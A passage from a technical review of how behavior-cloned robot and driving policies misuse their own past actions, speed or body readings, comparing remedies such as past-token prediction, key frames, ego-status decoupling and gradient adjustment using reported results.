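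The clones in these experiments are regression policies, which output one best estimate of the expert's action. Many newer robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them in steps into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. This lets them represent several good ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a regression policy may average the two paths and hit the obstacle, while a diffusion policy can pick a side.

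Torne and colleagues measured the action predictability ratio for regression and diffusion policies on three simulated tasks for robot arms. Their main text describes predicting each action from one past action, while their appendix describes using 15. Regression policies with long histories scored above 1, as Wen and colleagues would expect. Diffusion policies scored below 1 by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions, even though their input contains a long history.

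In the obstacle example, such a policy might start moving left, then draw a new sample and turn right. But random sampling makes actions harder to predict whatever the policy attends to, so a low ratio alone doesn't prove that the policy neglects its past.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that history is harmful, since a policy can evidently show some extra predictability and still use the history well. The regression policies had such a ratio on three tasks, and on all three they succeeded more often with a long history than with a short one. On the Square task, for example, their success rate rose from 19% to 78%.

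### Training a policy to reconstruct its past

Torne and colleagues propose nearly the opposite remedy to Wen and colleagues. In their method, past-token prediction, the policy receives the last 16 observations and must output both the actions taken at those steps and the actions to come. A "token" is one action in the sequence. The training error covers both past and future actions, so the policy has to retain information about what the robot has been doing. When the policy had to predict all 16 past actions, its ratio came close to the expert's.

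Past-token prediction doesn't train the policy to copy its past actions, because those actions are part of the output it must produce and its future actions must still match the expert's. When Torne and colleagues added the last 16 actions to the input without using past-token prediction, the policy still performed poorly, so lack of access to past actions wasn't what limited it.

The reconstructed past also helps choose actions while the robot is running. The policy draws several candidate sequences, each containing a reconstructed past and a proposed future. The program compares each reconstruction with the actions the robot actually took and picks the candidate with the smallest sum of squared differences. Suppose the arm has just moved 2 cm left twice. A candidate that reconstructs this as 2 cm and 1 cm scores 1, and one that reconstructs no movement scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the robot follows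 the first. Raising the number of candidates from one to five improved success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

The gains from the training method itself were much larger. Averaged over six simulated tasks, the success rates were:

| Kind of policy | Short history | Long history | Long history with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 49.5% | 16.5% | 80.7% |
| Regression | 31.3% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

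The diffusion policies gained most on tasks that require memory. In one, a robot picks up a block, moves it to the centre and must return it to where it started. Past-token prediction raised success on this task from 20% to 98%. On a simpler pushing task, a short history still worked slightly better. The regression policies gained little, which fits the idea that they were already using their past actions.

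Torne and colleagues tested real robots on four tasks that a policy can't solve from the current view alone, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing one mug with another. Success averaged 70% with past-token prediction and 15% with a short history. Policies with a long history but no past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks, often because they missed a grasp or placed an object inaccurately.

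### Accidental patterns in long histories

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that copying is only one of the accidental patterns a policy can pick up from a long history. For instance, a person might enter a password at a steady pace, so that elapsed time predicts how many buttons they have pressed. A robot that relied on elapsed time would miscount as soon as it missed a button.

In one experiment, a simulated robot enters a seven-digit password and has to remember how far it has got. A separate classifier predicted the number of buttons pressed from the policy's internal features, and did so very well on the expert's recordings. When the policy was acting, the classifier's error grew 7.2-fold for a policy trained to output 10 actions at a time and 2.9-fold for one trained to output 50. Training a policy to output more actions at a time evidently makes its features more reliable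 when it acts.

Mark and colleagues then trained the policy explicitly to predict the number of buttons pressed, which is the information it needs. This made the count more accurate on unseen expert recordings. But on the policy's own runs, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success score from 55.5% to 19.0%.

They conclude that the main problem is that demonstrations cover only a tiny share of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. A robot that misses the sugar twice before filling its spoon may have a history unlike any demonstration, even though it is at the same stage of the task as a robot that filled its spoon on the first try.

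Their method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), therefore replaces the full history with a few key frames. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks the robot's camera once a second for an event that matters to the task, such as a newly opened drawer. The policy receives the current view and the frames in which such events began. This leaves out the failed attempts in between, so the policy gets much the same input whether the robot missed the sugar twice or succeeded at once.

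On a real two-armed robot, the results were:

| Task | Current view only | Full history | Past-token prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap two mugs | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort and restack three pieces | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

The last row gives the average share of the task completed, and the other rows give success rates. The numbers of trials are small. For example, the 33.3% in the drawer task is six successes out of 18.

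Past-token prediction helped where past movements reveal the stage of the task. To reconstruct its movements in the mug task, for example, a policy must keep track of which mug it has already moved. In the marshmallow task, the arm pulls away from the pile in the same way whether or not it has grasped any, so reconstructing the movement doesn't show whether the grasp succeeded. Policies with the full history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. Mark and colleagues describe this as replaying the demonstrated sequence regardless of what the robot currently sees. This resembles copying a single action, except that the policy copies a whole routine.

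*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) disputes that long histories are so fragile. The team trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of data, history lengths and network designs. With a suitable design and enough demonstrations, simply lengthening the history often worked. Torne and colleagues' network design did badly in these tests, which may explain some of the poor results they reported for long histories.

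Policies with long histories seldom failed because they forgot what had happened earlier. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre and then back to the side it came from. With only 24 demonstrations, these policies often couldn't push the block successfully, but when they could, they usually returned it to the correct side. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting followed by covariate shift. In the Square task, a longer history reduced the error on both training and held-out recordings but also lowered the success rate, although this result comes from a single training run. Copying previous movements would produce the same pattern, and they say that whether causal confusion affects diffusion policies still needs rigorous study.

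They are also sceptical about past-token prediction. The original diffusion policy already included it, and it brought no consistent benefit on its own in their tests. Part of Torne and colleagues' gain seems to come from another step in their recipe, which trains the image encoder on short histories and then freezes it. Choosing among samples made almost no difference, with 176 successes out of 200 against 175 in Square. Mark and colleagues, however, found that a frozen encoder lowered the password score from 55.5% to 43.5%. It is unclear which part of the recipe produces the gain, and the answer may depend on the task.

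Mark and colleagues found that with enough demonstrations of the mug task, the full history worked as well as key frames. Agarwal and colleagues had a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations and no key frames, though on a different robot. Both results favour the covariate-shift explanation that Spencer and colleagues gave for the earlier experiments.

Plain copying still occurs in new policies. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy to fly a drone through simulated forests using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It learned from about 5.5 million frames of an expert planning program, and its input included the last velocity command. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 of its test missions. Replacing the last command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by a median of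 0.85 metres per second, compared with 0.01 for replacing the camera image or the goal.

The two conditions set out by Wen and colleagues may explain why the drone's policy copied its last command while Torne and colleagues' diffusion policies did the opposite. The drone's last command was in its input, and in the expert's flights it was typically within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one. Torne and colleagues used several sets of human demonstrations with varied strategies, in which the last action probably predicts the next one less well. A drone policy trained without the last command copied the measured velocity instead and also failed every mission.

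## Self-driving cars that plan from their own speed

When Lee trained a drone policy without its last command as an input, the policy copied its measured velocity instead. Self-driving cars trained by behavior cloning can develop a similar fault. After stopping, at a red light for example, they tend not to start again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*.

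The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The expert was a program that was given the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The clone received one camera image, its own speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". A single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, and without the speed the clone couldn't learn when to accelerate or brake.

In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light stays stopped in almost every frame. This is the traffic light example again, with "speed is zero" in place of "last action was brake".

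Codevilla and colleagues counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data, and most of the best results came from only 10 hours, which suggests that more recordings alone won't cure the fault. They attribute this to variety growing more slowly than the number of ordinary frames, so the extra hours add a lot of waiting and few new situations. However, all the recordings came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, and more varied data might have helped.

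### Predicting speed from the image

To address this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. Free road ahead, bends and the state of the traffic lights all help with this prediction, so the network has to pick them out. The part that chooses the controls uses the same image features, so it can draw on them as well as the speedometer. For instance, the car in the recordings is usually moving when the light is green and the road is empty. Once the network has learned this, such an image gives it some evidence that the car should be moving, even when the speed reading is zero.

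The percentages of successful runs, without and with the second task, were:

| Traffic | Training town, without | Training town, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

These figures count every kind of failure, so they don't show how many of the extra successes came from cars that restarted properly. Some cars still got stuck. The random seed used in training also mattered a great deal. Of two clones that differed only in their seed, one collided more often and the other tended to stop when nothing was in its way.

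Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* that speed prediction leads to many collisions, probably because it overcorrects. Their network first predicts whether there is a reason to stop, such as a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, then uses that prediction to choose the controls. During training, they also add random noise to the car's speed and last commands, making these inputs less reliable. They report that inertia almost disappeared.

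They also point out that a car can stay stopped because its vision system mistakes a piece of scenery for a pedestrian or a red light, and the car waits for the obstacle to go away. An eight-second rule can't distinguish this from inertia, although the two faults need different fixes.

### A planner without cameras or lidar

The inertia problem shows up when a cloned policy drives a car, but much research on planning has used recordings from nuScenes. This public dataset contains 1,000 short drives, mainly in Boston and Singapore, recorded with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The planner proposes the car's positions over the next three seconds. The main measure, L2 error, is the distance in metres between those positions and where the human driver went. A second measure is how often the proposed path would hit something.

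Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner that received no camera or lidar data at all. Its input was 21 numbers, which gave the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A small network with two hidden layers turned these into a path. The table compares it with VAD, a leading planner of the time that used cameras as well as ego status:

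| Input | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions and headings | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| The same, plus acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| The same, plus velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| The same, plus the command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD, with cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

The planner without cameras cut the average L2 error by about 20%. VAD collided less often, but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

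Simple physics explains most of this. A car that is doing 10 m/s and gaining 1 m/s every second will travel 34.5 m in three seconds. A plan that assumes constant speed predicts 30 m. A plan that also uses the acceleration gets the distance exactly right if the driver keeps the pedal where it is, as drivers often do over three seconds.

The command also gives the planner some information about the future that it would otherwise have to infer from the road. Zhai and colleagues followed the common practice of deriving the command from the recording, so "turn left" means that the human's car moved more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds.

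They call their planner "an impractical toy" and present it as evidence against the test. They also found a fault in the collision measure. It places cars and pedestrians on a grid of half-metre squares, which is so coarse that it counts about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although the drivers hit nothing.

### Blank images and false speeds

Ego status is enough for a planner without cameras to score well, but that doesn't show that planners with cameras rely on it too. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether they do.

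They first removed the past positions from Zhai and colleagues' planner, because a human driver had produced them and the planner would not have that history when driving by itself. The average error was still 0.35 m. UniAD, another leading camera-based planner, had an error of 0.46 m with ego status in its planning module and 1.03 m with no ego status anywhere. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 m.

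They then took a trained VAD planner and interfered with one input at a time:

| Change to VAD's input | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Paths crossing the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Simulated snow on the images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
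| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its planned path moved only slightly further from the human driver's. Its error was still smaller than the 0.72 m error of a version with working cameras but no ego status in its planning module.

A planner should depend on speed, since a car at rest can't cover the same ground in three seconds as one doing 10 m/s. Any sensible planner would draw a shorter path if its speedometer read zero, so the large errors in the speed tests don't prove on their own that VAD was using a shortcut. The blank images are much stronger evidence, because the road and the other cars ought to affect the plan. Removing them changed little, although 50% more paths crossed the edge of the road.

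Li and colleagues also examined what their own simple planner had learned from its images. Without ego status, its internal map of the scene was most active in the area ahead of the car. With ego status, the activity gathered close around the car and often behind it, and training converged very quickly. They suggest that ego status removed the need to extract anything from the images. The shortcut may form because speed and acceleration already account for most of the human driver's path, leaving only a small error from which the network could learn to use the images.

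### What the test rewards

Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, so a planner that continues the current motion is usually right. The open-loop format adds to the problem because the speed reading always comes from the human's car and therefore reflects what the human saw, as the expert's "brake" did at the red light.

Useful vision can even make the average scores worse. When Li and colleagues also trained their simple planner without ego status to recognise the road map, its average L2 error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m. But its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, and fewer of its paths crossed the edge of the road. The improvement on turns barely affected the average because only 13% of the test samples were turns.

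Li and colleagues added the edge-of-road measure, which distinguishes the planners better. Their planner without cameras crossed the edge in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD with ego status. But the measure can also be misleading. VAD got its best result on it when the speed reading was zero, because a very short path seldom leaves the road.

These results show that a good nuScenes score is weak evidence that a planner can perceive its surroundings, and that at least one leading planner, as trained on nuScenes, made little use of its cameras. The same design might learn to use them from recordings in which the car's speed was less predictive of its path over the next three seconds.

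### The case for better recordings

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are still worth having, and that their problems come from the test data and the measures. It argues that straight driving hides differences between planners, and that turns reveal them. Of the 6,019 test samples, 5,309 had the command to go straight. UniAD's average error was 0.98 m on those samples, 1.48 m on left turns and 1.27 m on right turns. The paper's own planner, UAD, had the lowest error in all three groups, and it also did better than VAD in the CARLA simulator. Scoring recordings is much quicker than running a simulator, which matters to a team comparing dozens of designs.

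The paper also shows that the reported error depends heavily on how it is averaged. Some teams report the error at exactly three seconds, and others report the mean of all errors up to that point. UniAD's overall error is 1.03 m by the first convention and 0.69 m by the second. Zhai and colleagues listed the 1.03 m beside their own planner's 0.29 m, which used the second convention, so part of that gap comes from the difference in conventions.

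Harder recordings don't solve everything, however. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, used nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,300 hours of driving from four cities and a simulator in which the planner controls the car. They trained versions of one planner that differed in what they knew about their own car. All scores are out of 100:

| What the planner knows about its own car | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
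|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.20 | 56.50 | 56.28 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| The same, plus velocity | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| The same, plus acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| The same, plus steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

The planner with the best open-loop score drove by far the worst. Wang and colleagues found the same reversal when they added a trail of past positions. The reversal also appeared on a set of scenarios chosen because a rule-based planner did badly on them. There, the planner with past motion scored 88.25 in open loop and 48.60 in closed loop with recorded traffic, while the one with only position and heading scored 71.43 and 68.44. The open-loop score was therefore unreliable on harder scenes too, and the past motion in those recordings was still the human driver's.

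In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, hiding the car's speed from the planner helped only when training also included random disturbances to the car's starting state, which taught the planner to recover from small deviations. Without the disturbances, the planner given only the car's position and heading scored 71.86, and the one also given its velocity and acceleration scored 80.67. With them, the first scored 85.99 and the second 81.76. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the second planner gained so little because it was extrapolating from the car's own motion. When they changed the steering reading given to such a planner during a left turn, its planned path ran off the road.

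Their remedy keeps the readings as inputs but randomly withholds velocity, acceleration or steering angle from the network during training, much as *Recovering the View* withheld the robot's body readings. This raised the closed-loop score of the planner with all the readings from 83.19 to 86.48 with recorded traffic, and from 74.79 to 80.59 with reactive traffic.

### How recent planners use ego status

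Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the network's design. In planners such as VAD, ego status enters early, when the network builds its overhead picture of the scene, so every later stage can use it. In their planner, AdaptiveAD, one branch plans from a picture of the scene built without ego status, and the other plans mainly from the car's own motion. A final module compares the two plans and produces the path.

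Without ego status, the first branch can't correct for the car's movement between frames, so moving objects blur. Tang and colleagues therefore train the first branch's picture of the scene to resemble the sharper one in the second branch. They acknowledge that this could leak some ego status into the first branch, but argue that the leak is minimal because the training concentrates on the areas around other road users.

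In AdaptiveAD's tests on nuScenes, its error was 0.47 m, against 0.61 m for VAD. With the speed reading set to zero, the errors rose to 4.08 m and 5.54 m. Both had grown roughly ninefold, so AdaptiveAD was still more accurate but hardly less sensitive to the speed reading in relative terms. The difference was clearer with an unrealistic reading of 100 m/s, which gave errors of 5.06 m for AdaptiveAD and 14.93 m for VAD.

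They repeated the test in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult routes in CARLA:

| Speed reading | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Halved | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| Increased by half | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| Set to zero | 14.63 | 19.91 |

AdaptiveAD kept 40% of its score when the speed reading was zero, and VAD kept 33%. As in Li and colleagues' test, some loss is reasonable, because a car can't drive well with a broken speedometer. Blanking the cameras would show more directly whether the new design uses the camera images.

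A planner's own earlier plans are self inputs too. Many planners make a new plan several times a second and feed the last one back in, which keeps the car from swerving between alternatives. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All History Helps* that an old plan is useful in steady driving but becomes outdated when the car brakes, stops or restarts. Its steering may still be right while its speed is wrong. MomAD, an earlier planner, assigns its old candidate plans weights that always add up to one. This step can give one old candidate more weight than another, but it can't reject them all.

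The planner StableDrive adds a correction based on its last plan to the current one, and the network learns how large the correction should be in each situation. It looks back only one planning cycle, which worked better than two or four. During training, an extra module also teaches the planner to recognise whether the car is standing, accelerating, cruising or slowing down.

On nuScenes, over horizons of up to six seconds, StableDrive had an average error of 1.20 m and a collision rate of 0.66%, compared with 1.41 m and 0.90% for MomAD. Liu and colleagues also selected 189 moments when the car was stopping, restarting or clearly changing speed. In those cases, the collision rate fell from 3.08% to 1.49%, a difference of about three cases, and the average error barely changed (1.37 m to 1.32 m). The tests are also open loop, so a stale plan can raise the error but can't keep the car stopped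 at a green light.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLAP-AD, a method that imitates the expert's path but not the expert's speed. It scores candidate speeds along that path for the risk of collision and for whether the car could stop in time at a red light or stop sign. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of v²/(2d). At 10 m/s, that is a comfortable 2 m/s² with 25 m to go and a hard 5 m/s² with 10 m to go.

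The expert's speed is not a training target here, so the network has no examples that would teach it that stopped cars stay stopped. A simple controller still uses the current speed to work out how much throttle or brake will reach the chosen speed. On Bench2Drive, CLAP-AD raised UniAD's driving score by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7. However, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues mainly wanted to let users choose how fast the car drives, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding inertia.

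The most direct comparison with and without ego status comes from Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*. They trained planners on nuPlan either by cloning or by letting the planner drive in a simulator, where the other cars follow their recorded paths. In the simulator, the planner earns a reward at each step for being where the expert was at that moment:

reward = 0.7 × exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 × exp(−Δv / 4),

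where δ is the distance to the expert's position, κ is how far the expert moved in that step, and Δv is the difference in speed. (The full formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) A car that matches the expert exactly earns 1. Suppose it stays at a green light while the expert, now 30 m ahead, drives at 10 m/s and covers 1 m per step. It then earns about 0.025, and it goes on losing reward at every step. In cloning, the same mistake would have cost it one wrong prediction.

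The closed-loop scores with recorded traffic were:

| Network | Training | Without ego status | With ego status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer | Cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Simple network | Driving in the simulator | 78.79 | 90.38 |

Ego status made both cloned planners worse, the simple network only slightly. Canevaro and colleagues also cite a loss of about 10 points in Diffusion Planner, another cloned planner. When the same simple network learned by driving, ego status improved its score by more than 11 points, without anyone having to hide an input or identify the misleading one. This fits Spencer and colleagues' covariate-shift account, in which a simulator can be enough to repair a cloned policy. It also agrees with de Haan and colleagues' finding that adding the previous action did not significantly harm GAIL, which also learns by acting.

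## A robot arm trained at one table height

Cloned driving planners can rely too heavily on their own speed, and cloned robot arms on the height of their own gripper. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing body readings from robot policies, but they first tested a policy that received them. The robot had to pick up a pen from a table and put it in a pen holder.

Operators controlled the arm remotely to record 300 demonstrations, about five hours in all. The table was 80 cm high in every demonstration, and the holder always stood in the same place. Zhao and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune π0, a widely used pretrained VLA. The model's input included the gripper's position and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera.

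The policy succeeded in all 30 trials with the table at 80 cm, but failed in all 30 at 72 cm and at 90 cm.

The researchers then shifted the gripper height reported to the policy to compensate for the change in table height. For example, if the table is 8 cm lower, adding 8 cm to the reading gives the same value as in training at the same distance above the table. With this correction, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at both new heights.

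This is strong evidence that the height reading caused the failures. The cameras and the network stayed the same, so the images evidently contained enough information to do the task. In training, a reading of 95 cm meant the gripper was 15 cm above the table. With a 90 cm table, the same reading means it is 5 cm above, and a policy that relies on the reading will keep lowering the gripper when it should be closing it.

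The number of successes out of 30 was:

| What the policy receives | 72 cm table | 80 cm table | 90 cm table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body readings | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Body readings, shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Body readings, with noise of up to 5 cm added to the height | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| No body readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No body readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

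The noise made the height reading less reliable, so the policy gained more from using the images. Removing the body readings worked even better, and wide-angle cameras fixed most of the remaining failures. Two other kinds of policy, including a diffusion policy, gave similar results with the wide-angle cameras. Both failed every trial at the new heights when they had body readings, but succeeded in 93% and 87% of trials without them.

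Adding demonstrations at more table heights helped surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations at each of ten heights from 75 to 84 cm. A policy that trained on these and received body readings succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm, compared with 63% for the noise method using the same cameras. Both test heights were outside the range of the demonstrations, by 3 cm and 6 cm, so the result shows that the policy extrapolated badly, but not that demonstrations covering the whole range would fail.

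### What the policy outputs and what it sees

Even without body readings, a policy can memorise the training layout through its output. Zhao and colleagues compared four kinds of action output in policies trained without body readings. With each kind, the policy succeeded every time in the training layout. With relative gripper movements, such as "2 cm down", the policy succeeded in 98% of trials at new table heights and 58% when the holder had moved sideways by 5 or 10 cm. With the other three kinds, it failed every time in both tests.

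It is easy to see why absolute actions fail. A policy that has learned to send the gripper to a height of 82 cm will stop 10 cm above a 72 cm table. Relative joint angles fail for a less obvious reason. The movement of the gripper, Δp, depends on both the change in the joint angles, Δθ, and the angles the arm starts from, θ:

Δp = f(Δθ, θ).

A simplified example is a straight arm 60 cm long that turns only at the shoulder. If it starts level and turns down by 10 degrees, the gripper drops 10.4 cm and moves 0.9 cm back towards the shoulder. If it starts 10 degrees below level, the same command lowers the gripper by 10.1 cm and moves it back 2.7 cm. The extra 1.8 cm is enough to make the gripper miss a pen. The view of the pen from the gripper may be the same at both table heights, but the arm needs a different joint command at each.

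A policy without body readings also needs to see everything relevant to the task. With only the overhead camera, it succeeded in 22% of trials at new heights. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised this to 98%. Removing the overhead camera then raised it to 100%, and success with a moved holder rose from 58% to 100%. The difference was even larger in harder tests:

| Change | With overhead camera | Without overhead camera |
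|---|---|---|
| Table raised to 100 cm | 0% | 100% |
| Pen holder twice as high | 47% | 87% |
| Pen holder moved 20 cm | 0% | 80% |

A wrist camera 5 cm above a pen records much the same image at any table height. An overhead camera is fixed, so its image changes when the table is higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to these unfamiliar images. The overhead camera can also show where the arm is, so it may restore some of the information they had removed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

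Across all the real-world tasks, removing the body readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% with sideways changes. The tasks included folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. However, a policy that relies only on images can be sensitive to the background, and it may need more training if the robot is moved to another room.

### Why training favours the body reading

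A policy with both cameras and body readings could learn to use each where it helps, but it may not. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The body state is a short list of numbers that changes clearly as the arm moves, while the corresponding changes in an image may affect only a few pixels. Training therefore reduces error faster by using the body state, which leaves little error from which the visual part can learn. Ego status may have the same effect in a driving planner.

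Their policy has one encoder for images and another for body readings. The predicted action is

â = (ψ_s(f_s) + ψ_v(f_v)) · W + b,

where f_s and f_v are the features from the body readings and the images, ψ_s and ψ_v are the parts of the next layer that process them, and W and b are shared. By the chain rule, the update to the image encoder's parameters ω_v is proportional to

(∂L/∂â) × (∂â/∂f_v) × (∂f_v/∂ω_v).

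With squared error, the first factor is 2(â − a), where a is the expert's action. If â is already close to a because of the body readings, this factor is small and the image encoder hardly changes.

In a toy example, the expert's action is 1, the body reading is 1, and the visual cue is only 0.1. The policy predicts the action by multiplying each of the two inputs by a weight and adding the results. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the body reading's weight grows ten times as fast. Training ends with weights of about 0.99 and 0.099, so the body reading contributes 99% of the predicted action and the image contributes 1%.

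The equation alone doesn't prove that the image encoder ends up poorly trained. Where the body readings aren't enough to predict the expert's action, the error remains and the encoder keeps learning from it. This applies to Lu and colleagues' tasks, because the target object's position varies and the body readings don't reveal it.

They tested this more directly by freezing the trained image encoder and training a new output network on its features alone. In a task where the robot fits a part onto a base, the resulting policy succeeded in 61% of trials, and 45% when the objects were in new positions. A policy trained on images from the start succeeded in 83% and 78% of trials, respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because the second policy could adjust its image encoder to the task, but it supports the idea that the body readings had held back visual learning.

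### Swapping policies for ten timesteps

To find out when the body readings do harm, Lu and colleagues ran the image-only policy on the same assembly task. For ten timesteps, they replaced its actions with those of the policy that also had body readings. Both policies received the same observations during those steps.

The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it clearly lowered success when the arm had to locate the base or fit the part onto it. Lu and colleagues call these moments motion transitions, because the arm has to change what it is doing and needs vision to find its next target. These moments also demand the most precision, so any weaker policy might reduce success most there.

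Lu and colleagues report that policies given both images and body readings performed 15.8% worse overall than policies given images alone. Their remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), keeps the body readings but slows learning from them around motion transitions.

GAP first divides each demonstration into stretches in which the gripper moves and turns in a consistent direction and its opening changes consistently. A small network then estimates ρ, the probability that a given timestep belongs to a transition. During training, the update to the parameters ω_s of the body-reading encoder becomes

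ω_s ← ω_s − λ(1 − ρ)η∇L,

where η is the ordinary learning rate and λ is 0.3. If ρ is 0.9, the encoder takes 3% of its ordinary step, and if ρ is 0.1, it takes 27%. Lu and colleagues describe a larger λ as slowing the encoder more, which doesn't match this formula as printed, so there is some doubt about the exact rule. In either case, a higher ρ means less learning from the body readings.

The average success rates were:

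| Policy | Eight simulated tasks | Six real-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 72.6% | 63% |
| Images and body readings | 62.8% | 43% |
| The same, with body readings hidden at random in training | 73.3% | 58% |
| The same, with GAP | 80.7% | 83% |

Random hiding brought the policy's success back to about the level of images alone, and GAP raised it well above that. Body readings therefore seem to be useful once the visual part has had time to train. In four of the simulated tasks, with objects in new positions, average success was 58% with images only, 43% with body readings added and 69% with GAP.

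GAP also raised the frozen image encoder's score in the assembly task from 61% to 74%, and from 45% to 69% when objects were in new positions. The timing of the adjustment also matters. When Lu and colleagues used a clustering method that identified the transitions less accurately, average success across the eight simulated tasks was only 69%.

However, the method needs careful tuning. Lu and colleagues normally apply it for the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. When they applied it for the first 90, success in the assembly task fell from 94% to 72%, slightly below the 75% that a policy achieved with no adjustment.

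### A controlled comparison in familiar kitchens

By contrast, *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, the simulated kitchen study from August 2026, found that the current body reading raised average success slightly, from 54.6% to at most 57.7%. Its models were all versions of π0.5, a newer VLA.

One of its five ways of supplying the reading writes it as text in the prompt, for example, and another sends it straight to the part of the model that generates movements. The researchers divided the 45 tasks into three families of 15 and trained a separate model for each:

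| Type of task | No body readings | Worst of the five ways | Best of the five ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and moving objects | 61.7% | 61.6% | 68.7% |
| Doors, drawers and similar | 62.7% | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| Knobs, switches and appliances | 39.5% | 38.3% | 42.8% |

A different method came out best in each task family. Text in the prompt gave the largest gain for moving objects but helped much less with doors and drawers. Picking the best of five results afterwards makes the gains look larger than they are. The current reading probably helps a little on average, by an amount that depends on the task.

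A short history of readings helped more than the current reading alone. In tests of 1 to 96 frames on the single-stage tasks, eight was a good general choice. Long histories hurt performance most on tasks with knobs and switches, perhaps because old readings interfere with precise movements.

Giving eight frames to the movement-generating part raised success on the multi-stage tasks by 10.8 points. The test with eight copies of the current frame suggests that about 2.6 of those points could come from having more input slots, and the other 8.2 from the changes between frames.

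In one task, the history helped mainly with the last step. The robot had to take out two items for making toast and then go back to close the cabinet. With one frame, it placed both items in 64% of trials and went on to close the cabinet in 30%. With eight frames, the figures were 68% and 56%. The policy probably used recent movement as a sign that the robot had finished with the items.

Replacing this policy's true history with copies changed the chosen action about five times as much at the boundaries between stages as in the middle of a stage. Lu and colleagues found that body readings did harm at motion transitions, which resemble these boundaries. The two findings are compatible because a robot can use its recent movement to work out which step comes next, but can locate the next object only with the camera.

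### New layouts and familiar ones

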